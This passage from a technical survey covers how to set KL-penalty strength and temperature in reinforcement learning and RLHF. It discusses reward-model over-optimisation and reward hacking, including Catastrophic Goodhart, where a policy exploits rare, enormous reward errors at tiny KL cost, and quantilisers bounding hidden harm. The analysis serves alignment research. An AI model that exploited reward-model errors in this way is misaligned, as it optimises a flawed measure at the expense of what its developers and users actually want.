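The first term is the price of randomness and the second is the price of optimism about untried actions. A small α reduces the first and increases the second. Letting α change over time and balancing the two terms gives the schedule

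α_t = √( σ²A(1 + log t) / (4t log A) )

With ten actions and σ = 1, the temperature is 0.25 after 100 rounds, 0.03 after 10,000 and 0.004 after a million. It is proportional to σ, so it scales with the rewards if σ does. The resulting regret is within logarithmic factors of the best possible.

O'Donoghue also derives a version without a schedule, in which the learner chooses the α that gives the tightest bound under its current beliefs. This problem is convex, so a standard solver can handle it. If all actions have the same estimated mean and their uncertainties have variance v, the optimal α is √(v/(2 log A)). The temperature then follows the learner's uncertainty and goes to zero when no uncertainty remains.

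For problems with several steps, the schedule also requires the number of states and the episode length, and mean rewards must lie between 0 and 1. The worst-case values of α are high, as TRPO's theoretical penalty was. With 100 states, 4 actions, episodes of 10 steps and σ = 0.5, α is still 2.4 after 1,000 episodes and takes about 1.1 million episodes to fall below 0.1.

A designer can't just copy the schedule into soft actor-critic, because without the bonus K-learning becomes soft Q-learning, to which the regret bound does not apply. In the failed bandit example, the bonus on the neglected action grows as α falls, which brings the learner back to that action. The bonus also requires trial counts or reliable uncertainties, which large neural networks rarely provide.

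### Temperature as a learning rate

In some continuous-time problems, researchers can calculate both how much random actions reduce performance and how much they speed up learning. *Continuous-time Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Quadratic Variation Penalty* (Jia, 2026) studies an investor who divides wealth between a stock and a safe bond without knowing the stock's average return or volatility. The policy draws the fraction of wealth held in the stock from a Gaussian whose variance is proportional to the temperature α. A higher temperature makes this fraction vary more, which provides more information and speeds up learning much as a higher learning rate does. It also adds noise to the updates and lowers the investor's return.

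The best schedule depends on whether the investor bears the cost of the random choices:

| Policy whose losses count | Temperature at episode n | Total loss after N episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the learned policy | constant | order of (log N)⁴ |
| Random policy used for learning | proportional to 1/√n | about √N |

In Jia's simulations, the best policy puts 44% of wealth in the stock, which improves the annual risk-adjusted log return by about 0.018. By the paper's formula, randomness at the optimal variance lowers this return by α/2, or 0.5 at α = 1. That loss is about 28 times the gain, so a constant α of 1 makes sense only if the random trades are made in a simulator. When only the mean policy's losses were counted, a constant α of 0.3 did worse in the long run than values of 1 and 3.

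Much of the training in the earlier sections also takes place in simulators or on stored prompts, where a bad action wastes only computation. For such training, Jia's result supports keeping the temperature up and removing the randomness afterwards. But the proof covers a single investment problem in which the form of the solution is known. It also gives only the rate at which α should fall, so the designer must still choose the starting value.

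Huang and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Driven Exploration for a Class of Continuous-Time Indefinite Linear-Quadratic Reinforcement Learning Problems*, make the temperature depend on what the critic has learned. They study systems with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, and set

α_n = c × (average curvature of the learned value function) / b_n

where b_n grows as n^(1/4). The variance of the best random policy is again proportional to α divided by the curvature, so multiplying by the curvature makes the amount of randomness independent of the reward scale.

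Huang and Zhou criticise fixed schedules for needing extensive tuning and because they can move exploration in the wrong direction, but their own b_n is a fixed schedule, so only the scale of the temperature responds to data. The policy's actual variance adapts separately, through gradient steps. The constant c must also be large enough relative to how strongly the actions affect the system's noise, and the learner does not know the strength of this effect. Regret grows no faster than about N^(3/4), the same order as for an earlier method with a fixed schedule, although the adaptive version had lower regret in their experiments. The proof requires a one-dimensional state, and they leave the general case open.

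### Fast rates and what they measure

A separate line of work finds that KL regularisation reduces the data a learner needs. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that sees a prompt, chooses a response and observes a noisy reward. Their algorithm adds a bonus for uncertainty to its reward estimates. Its regret over T rounds grows as (log T)/β, whereas earlier bounds for such problems grow as √T. It needs on the order of 1/(βε) samples to come within ε of the optimum, instead of 1/ε².

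The improvement follows from the identity in the first section that a policy's shortfall is β times its KL divergence from the regularised optimum. If a learner's reward estimates are all within e of the truth, the policy that is optimal for those estimates has a divergence of at most e²/(2β²), so its shortfall is at most e²/(2β). With n samples the error is typically of order 1/√n, so the shortfall is of order 1/n, and its sum over the rounds grows logarithmically. Without a penalty, a small error can switch the policy to a different response, and the shortfall can be as large as 2e.

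But the shortfall is measured on the regularised objective, which changes with β. The bound improves steadily as β grows, because the optimal policy approaches the reference and there is less to learn. A designer who chose β for the best rate would therefore make it infinite and leave the reference policy untrained, which requires no data but gains no reward.

*Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) extends the fast rate to Q-learning from a fixed set of recorded episodes. The bound on the number of episodes needed by the basic algorithm includes the factor exp(H(H + 1)/β), where H is the length of an episode. With five steps and β = 1, this factor is about 10¹³. A second algorithm lowers the estimated value of actions that are rare in the data, which removes the exponential factor and keeps the fast rate.

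Both bounds also contain a coverage constant, the largest ratio of how often the regularised optimal policy visits a state-action pair to how often that pair appears in the data. In the three-action example, with data from the reference policy, this constant rises from 2.1 at β = 2 to 3.7 at β = 1 and 7.1 at β = 0.5. A weaker penalty therefore makes the problem harder through both 1/β and coverage.

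To compare coefficients fairly, we have to measure the loss in plain reward, so we add the loss caused by the penalty to the shortfall. Suppose the best response has a reference probability of e⁻⁵, about 0.7%, and every reward estimate is within 0.01 of the truth.

| β | Most the penalty can cost | Most the estimation errors can cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.055 |
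| 0.003 | 0.015 | 0.017 | 0.032 |
| 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.055 |

By this measure, the best coefficient is e/√(2 log(1/p)), where p is again the reference probability of the best response. It gives the smallest total, e√(2 log(1/p)), which is proportional to e and therefore to 1/√n, so the fast rate no longer holds. A learner that ignored the penalty and chose the response with the highest estimate would lose at most 0.02, less than the bound in any row of the table. If the estimates are equally accurate for every response, these bounds give no reason to prefer a positive β. The case for a positive β depends on the errors being larger for some responses than for others, particularly for those that the reference rarely produces.

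## Criteria based on errors in the reward

A reward model is trained on responses from the reference policy, so it is usually least accurate on responses that the reference policy rarely produces. Training then moves the policy toward the responses that the reward model scores too highly. This causes over-optimisation, where the measured reward keeps rising after the quality it is meant to measure has started to fall. Several criteria set the strength of the KL penalty according to how large these errors could be.

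### How true reward changes with distance

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect with a "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model had six billion parameters and labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the smaller models by PPO and by best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

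With d for the square root of the KL from the starting policy, the gold scores followed these curves:

best-of-n: true reward = d ( a − b d )

PPO: true reward = d ( a − b log d )

The constants a and b are fitted and change smoothly with the size of the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results up to 10 nats. The second formula cannot hold very close to the start, because its slope there is infinite.

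Setting the slope to zero puts the peak for PPO at d = exp(a/b − 1). The best distance is hard to predict because the exponential magnifies small errors in a/b. With a = 1, the peak is at a KL divergence of 403 nats if b is 0.25 and 106 nats if b is 0.30. A designer who trains to 403 nats when 106 is right loses 35% of the available gain, while the opposite mistake loses 14%. It is therefore better to err toward the shorter distance.

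Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty made the policy settle at a shorter distance, as stopping early would have done. At a given distance, it raised the measured reward but not the gold score, which widened the gap between measured and true reward. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds, β affects true reward only by changing how far the policy has moved when training ends, and a designer who can measure true reward at several checkpoints can keep the best one.

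PPO also used far more KL than best-of-n sampling to reach the same reward, so a KL budget chosen for one method doesn't suit the other. Policy size mattered less, as policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL. By contrast, successful runs of the Pythia models described earlier used different amounts of KL.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same shape in DPO and similar methods. It fitted the PPO formula to them, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the true quality. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL. Correcting for response length did not remove the decline in win rate.

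Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how the useful distance depends on the number of human comparisons, M. In their model, true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and a share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. They prove that the gain in true reward is at most

s √( 2 min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

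where K is the KL budget. Once K reaches the logarithm, a larger budget can't raise the limit. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, this happens at 8.7 nats. Nobody observes p, but a tenfold error in it shifts the budget by only about 2.3 nats.

They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, the highest true reward under best-of-n sampling followed √log M closely (R² = 0.992) and log M almost as closely (0.990), but growth in proportion to √M (0.803) or M (0.571) fitted badly. This is good evidence that more data helps slowly, but weaker evidence about the budget, because the fits are to the height of the peak and not the KL at which it occurs.

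### A coefficient from the size of the errors

Let X be the error in the reward of a response, the measured reward minus the true one. Suppose that X averages zero under the reference policy and is sub-Gaussian with scale σ, which roughly means that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Formally, for every number t,

log E₀ exp(tX) ≤ t²σ²/2

where E₀ is the average under the reference. (A constant error does no harm.)

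The identity from the first section now gives a limit on the error under any other policy π. Treat tX as the reward and set the coefficient to 1. The regularised objective of π can't exceed that of the best policy, which is log E₀ exp(tX). If π is K nats from the reference, then for any positive t

t E X − K ≤ t²σ²/2, and so E X ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives

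E X ≤ σ √(2K)

The true reward of π is therefore at least its measured reward minus σ√(2K). To maximise this guaranteed reward, the designer takes the policy with the highest measured reward at each K, which is the tilted policy, and then chooses K. One more nat adds β to the measured reward and σ/√(2K) to the possible error. At the best K these are equal:

β = σ / √(2K)

With σ = 0.5 and K = 8, β is 0.125. The error at that distance could be as large as 2.0, so the designer can be sure of an improvement only if the measured reward rises by more than 2.0.

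The formula links β to K, but finding their values also requires the measured reward, as in the three-action example. The table shows the guaranteed gain over the reference policy for three sizes of error. The guaranteed gain is the gain in measured reward minus σ√(2K).

| β | KL (nats) | Measured gain | Guaranteed gain, σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
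| 1 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| 0.5 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 0.44 | 0.13 | −0.02 |
| 0.25 | 2.11 | 1.56 | 0.53 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| approaching 0 | 2.30 | 1.60 | 0.53 | 0.10 | −0.12 |

The best coefficient is about 0.24 for σ = 0.5 and about 0.4 for σ = 0.7. For σ = 0.8, the equation still has a solution near β = 0.55, but the guaranteed gain there is negative, so the designer should keep the reference policy unchanged, which is equivalent to using an infinite coefficient.

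If the measured reward is normally distributed under the reference, with standard deviation s, the tilted policy gains s√(2K) in measured reward, and the guaranteed gain is (s − σ)√(2K). When s exceeds σ, the guaranteed gain grows without limit as β falls. Otherwise, moving away from the reference is not worthwhile. The criterion gives a moderate coefficient only when the measured reward eventually grows more slowly than √K, as it must when rewards have a maximum.

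The limit also assumes that the policy moves in the worst direction, toward errors alone. A real policy moves toward high measured reward, which is partly true reward. Gao and colleagues work out the case where the error is independent of the true reward and both are normally distributed. Each then contributes to the gain in measured reward in proportion to its variance. If the true reward has a standard deviation of 1 and the error 0.5, a policy at a KL divergence of 8 nats gains 4.5 in measured reward, of which 3.6 is real and 0.9 is error. True reward never declines in this case, so there would be no reason to penalise movement. Their gold scores did decline, which they attribute mainly to reward models failing on responses unlike their training data.

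A designer could estimate σ by having people rate responses from the reference policy and comparing the ratings with the reward model's scores. A few hundred ratings would show the typical error but not the extremes. In the example with K = 8, the limit of 2.0 is four times σ, and a normal distribution exceeds four standard deviations about once in 32,000 draws. With ordinary sampling, a designer would need tens of thousands of ratings to check whether such errors are as rare as assumed.

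### When large errors are too common

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the case where the assumption fails. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above x falls more slowly than any exponential. The average E₀ exp(tX) is then infinite for every positive t, so the derivation above gives no limit.

"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the measured reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, then for any chosen reward and any positive KL limit, some policy within the limit has a higher expected measured reward. Suppose that errors above x have probability 1/x³. An error above a million then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. A policy that raises this to 10⁻⁵, and otherwise copies the reference, gains at least 10 in expected measured reward with a KL of only 0.0003 nats. With normally distributed errors and σ = 1, a gain of 10 from errors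 would require a KL of at least 50 nats.

No value of β solves this problem, because the reward gained can always outweigh the penalty. If the true reward is not heavy-tailed, such a policy is barely better than the reference, since it almost always does what the reference does. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They don't claim that training must find such a policy, since other policies also score well.

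If the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no maximum, lowering β toward zero makes the true reward of the optimal policy grow without limit. Without independence, the true reward can fall even with light tails. This can happen when a reward model overrates long answers, because its error then depends on the kind of answer.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models for heavy tails. Scores from Starling 7B on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, while its scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Because 16,000 samples give little information about events rarer than one in 16,000 (about 10 nats), they also searched directly for inputs with high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring input they found in 1% of its responses would need 13 nats of KL divergence and raise its average reward by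 less than 0.03, so it would gain almost nothing from the exploit. Light tails in the measured reward suggest, but don't prove, that the error also has light tails.

The simplest protection is to limit the reward to a fixed range. If the measured and true rewards both lie between 0 and 1, the error is sub-Gaussian with σ at most 1. But at a KL divergence of 8 nats, the bound on the error is then 4, which is useless because the error can't exceed 1 anyway.

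### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, replace the assumption about tails with a correlation. They call the measured reward a proxy and suppose that it has a correlation of r with the true reward under the reference policy. Their measure of distance is the chi-squared divergence:

χ² = E₀ ( π/π₀ − 1 )²

The argument is short. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus a remainder with variance 1 − r². When the policy changes from π₀ to π, the average of the remainder can rise by at most √(1 − r²) × √χ², by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Therefore

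gain in true reward ≥ ( gain in proxy − √(1 − r²) √χ² ) / r

In the proxy's original units, the designer should maximise expected reward minus λ√χ², with

λ = (standard deviation of the proxy) × √(1 − r²)

If the proxy's standard deviation is 1, λ is 0.6 when the correlation is 0.8 and 0.14 when it is 0.99. λ scales with the reward, but it can't serve as a KL coefficient because it multiplies a quantity other than the KL divergence.

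The proof requires only finite variances. In the heavy-tailed example above, the KL is 0.0003 but √χ² is 10,000, because the chi-squared divergence averages the ratio π/π₀, whereas KL averages the logarithm of that ratio. The chi-squared penalty therefore stops the policy from exploiting rare, enormous errors.

However, its guarantee soon stops holding. The next table covers policies that choose at random from a top share of responses, ranked by proxy reward. The proxy is assumed to be normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.8, and all gains are in standard deviations.

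| Share kept | KL (nats) | √χ² | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.69 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Top 25% | 1.39 | 1.7 | 1.27 | 0.29 |
| Top 10% | 2.30 | 3.0 | 1.75 | −0.06 |
| Top 1% | 4.61 | 9.9 | 2.67 | −4.1 |

Beyond about 2 nats, the theorem can't rule out harm, even with a fairly good proxy. With a correlation of 0.99, the guaranteed gain for the top 1% is about 1.3.

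The unknown here is the correlation r, which is easier to estimate than σ because it depends less on rare events. With 400 rated responses from the reference policy, the standard error of a correlation near 0.8 is about 0.02. Noise in the ratings lowers the estimated correlation, which makes the penalty stronger than necessary.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in five environments. In tasks with many steps, small changes to actions can together lead to very different states, so they also penalised changes in the occupancy measure, the distribution of states and actions that the policy visits. For a single response to a prompt, this is the same as penalising changes to actions. The table gives the median true reward over five runs.

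| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | RLHF | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| KL, occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |

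Without a penalty, every policy did worse than its reference. For insulin dosing, nearly all the improvement over the usual KL penalty came from basing the penalty on occupancy, while in the gridworld most of it came from the chi-squared divergence. In RLHF, the difference between KL and chi-squared was smaller than the variation between runs. Each result uses the coefficient that gave the highest true reward, which a designer would not know, so the results support using this type of penalty but do not test the formula for λ. However, the chi-squared penalties tended to work over a wider range of coefficients.

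### Quantilisers

The policies in the table of top shares are quantilisers, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed as an alternative to full maximisation. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent tasked with making money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

A quantiliser ranks the reference policy's actions by measured reward and picks at random from the top fraction q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference. If actions have some hidden harm that is never negative, the average harm can grow to at most 1/q times its original value, however badly the reward misjudges it. A designer who knows the average harm c under the reference, and can tolerate an average of C, sets q = c/C. If c is 0.0001 and C is 0.01, q is 1%, which corresponds to a KL of 4.6 nats.

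A KL budget of 4.6 nats gives much weaker protection than the quantiliser. If the reference policy takes a disastrous action once in a million times, the quantiliser takes it at most once in 10,000, but a policy constrained only by the KL budget can take it 38% of the time.

A KL penalty on a bounded reward does give the quantiliser's guarantee if β is large enough. With rewards between 0 and R, the tilted policy multiplies no probability by more than exp(R/β), so the designer needs

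β ≥ R / log(1/q)

For R = 1 and q = 1%, β must be at least 0.22. At the common value of 0.001, the factor is e¹⁰⁰⁰, which is too large to give any protection.

This criterion depends on the average hidden cost under the reference policy, which is unknown. Records of that policy's behaviour can put an upper bound on the cost if people reviewing them would recognise the harm. If 300,000 responses contain no incident, the incident rate is below about one in 100,000 with 95% confidence. A quantiliser with q = 1% can raise that rate by at most a factor of 1/q = 100, which keeps it below about one in 1,000. For an agent that acts many times, q has to apply to the whole sequence of actions, because applying it to each step separately multiplies the bound by 1/q at every step.

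### Pessimism

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use pessimism to account for the limited data behind the reward model, judging each policy by the lowest value that the data can reasonably support. They show that if ε is the typical error of the estimated rewards on the reference policy's responses, the error under another policy is at most about ε√(1 + χ²). A penalty on χ² therefore penalises uncertainty about the reward as well as distance from the reference policy.

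Their algorithm, χPO, changes one line of DPO. Where DPO uses the log-ratio log(π/π₀), χPO uses

π/π₀ + log( π/π₀ )

This is equivalent to penalising the KL divergence plus half the chi-squared divergence, with the same β for both. Under a KL penalty alone, the optimal policy can multiply a response's probability by up to about exp(R/β), but with the combined penalty the factor is at most of order 1 + R/β.

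An example from the paper shows how much this matters for choosing β. One safe response has a reference probability of one half and a true reward of 0.5. Two rare responses, each with a probability of 1/(2n), have true rewards of 1 and 0, and everything else earns 0. A dataset of n comparisons can easily miss both rare responses, and the reward model may then swap their rewards. The table gives the true reward of the optimal policies in that case for n = 1,000. Always giving the safe response would earn 0.50.

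| β | KL penalty | Chi-squared plus KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.49 |

With the KL penalty, halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 turns a reasonable policy into one that nearly always gives the bad response. The combined penalty works about equally well over a tenfold range.

The theory also suggests a value for β. Leaving out constants, the loss compared with a target policy includes

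βC + ε²/β

where C is the target's coverage, the average of π/π₀ under the target policy. The first term is the cost of the penalty and the second is the cost of over-optimisation. Their sum is smallest at β = ε/√C. With ε = 0.01 and C = 25, this gives β = 0.002 and a loss of 0.10. A designer who doesn't know C can set β = ε, which makes β fall as 1/√n with n comparisons, but the loss in this example is then 0.26.

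The error ε can be estimated from held-out comparisons, but C depends on which policy is worth aiming for. Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to find the best β from data. The full bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards, so it shows how β should scale with the data but can't give a specific value for it.

### The reward as evidence

In the Bayesian interpretation from the first section, the reference policy is a prior and the optimal policy is the posterior after seeing the evidence exp(r/β). If the reward is the logarithm of a correctly calibrated likelihood, the natural value of the coefficient is β = 1, which gives Bayes' rule. Any other value gives the evidence too much or too little weight.

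Reward models for RLHF usually assume that the difference in reward between two responses is the log-odds that a person prefers one to the other. A difference of 1 means that 73% of people prefer the first. This difference multiplies the ratio of the two responses' probabilities by 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1, and one uncertain preference rarely justifies such confidence. In general, using β = 0.1 is equivalent to treating the reward as if ten independent observations had all given the same evidence.

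It is unknown how much independent evidence the reward contains, but a designer can check part of this on held-out comparisons. If the reward model fits people's choices best when all reward differences are multiplied by 0.5, it is overconfident, and β should be 2 if the aim is to count one judgement once. However, this calibrates the reward only as a prediction of people's choices. It doesn't show how strong a preference is as evidence of what the designer wants. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* acknowledges that the Bayesian interpretation offers limited guidance on choosing settings.

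Sometimes the reward is a log-likelihood. *From Label Priors to Task Evidence* (Chang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains a small policy to select frames from a long video so that a larger, frozen model can answer a question about the video. The prior is a policy trained on human labels of important frames, and the reward is the log-probability that the larger model gives to the correct answer. With β = 1, the optimal policy is the exact posterior over sets of frames.

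Even so, Chang and colleagues make β adjustable to control the regularisation and stabilise training. They also use GRPO, which divides the reward by the group's standard deviation, so the reward is no longer a log-likelihood. If the log-probabilities in a group have a standard deviation of 0.2, β would have to be 5 to restore Bayes' rule.

When evidence is certain, as with a reliable check of an answer, Bayes' rule corresponds to the limit as β approaches zero. This fits the very small or absent KL penalties common in RLVR.

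### Limiting the damage or repairing the reward

Two papers from 2026 object to using a KL penalty to deal with a faulty reward. Ackermann and colleagues point out that the penalty limits how much the policy can learn. Wang and colleagues add that staying close to a reference suppresses useful improvements and leaves open which objective the policy should pursue. The penalty restricts movement away from the reference regardless of whether the reward is accurate there.

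Wang and colleagues' alternative allows for every reward function near the measured one. For each prompt, the true rewards may differ from the measured ones by a total of up to δ, summed over all responses. The policy minimises its worst-case regret, the most it could lose compared with the best policy for the same true rewards:

regret = δ + max over responses of ( r − δπ ) − E r

In the worst case, the whole error falls on one response that has a high measured reward but a low probability under the policy. Giving some probability to each strong candidate guards against this. In the three-action example, the policy always takes the third action when δ = 1. The three actions have probabilities 0, 0.25 and 0.75 at δ = 2, and 0.17, 0.33 and 0.50 at δ = 6.

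They compared methods by the highest gold reward each achieved on held-out prompts at any point in training. Theirs reached 1.43, GRPO 1.27 and PPO 1.20. A more standard robust method, which maximises the worst-case reward instead of minimising regret, reached only 0.79 because it was too cautious.

The method replaces β with δ, which the designer also can't observe. Held-out ratings could show the typical error on individual responses, but not the sum of the errors over the vast number of possible responses. As δ grows, the exact solution approaches a uniform choice among all responses, so a language model would produce nonsense. The practical algorithm avoids this by using responses sampled from the policy.

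The gradient penalty that Ackermann and colleagues propose has a similar limit. It steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward, but they acknowledge that training could still converge to a broad region where the reward is consistently wrong. The penalty also has a coefficient to tune.

A more direct repair is to collect new comparisons on the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues extend their PPO formula to this case. If each of k rounds covers an equal part of the distance d, the final true reward rises by

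b d log k

This assumes that the constants stay the same in every round and that distances add up. Policies that move far benefit most, but each doubling of the number of rounds adds only a fixed amount to the benefit.

Adding comparisons from the same source is an even slower way to repair the reward. In Aouad and colleagues' model, raising the useful budget from 8 to 10 nats takes about 7.4 times as many comparisons and increases the maximum gain by 12%. Repairing the reward therefore moves the point where over-optimisation begins, but the designer still needs a penalty, a budget or a stopping rule to keep the policy from passing it.
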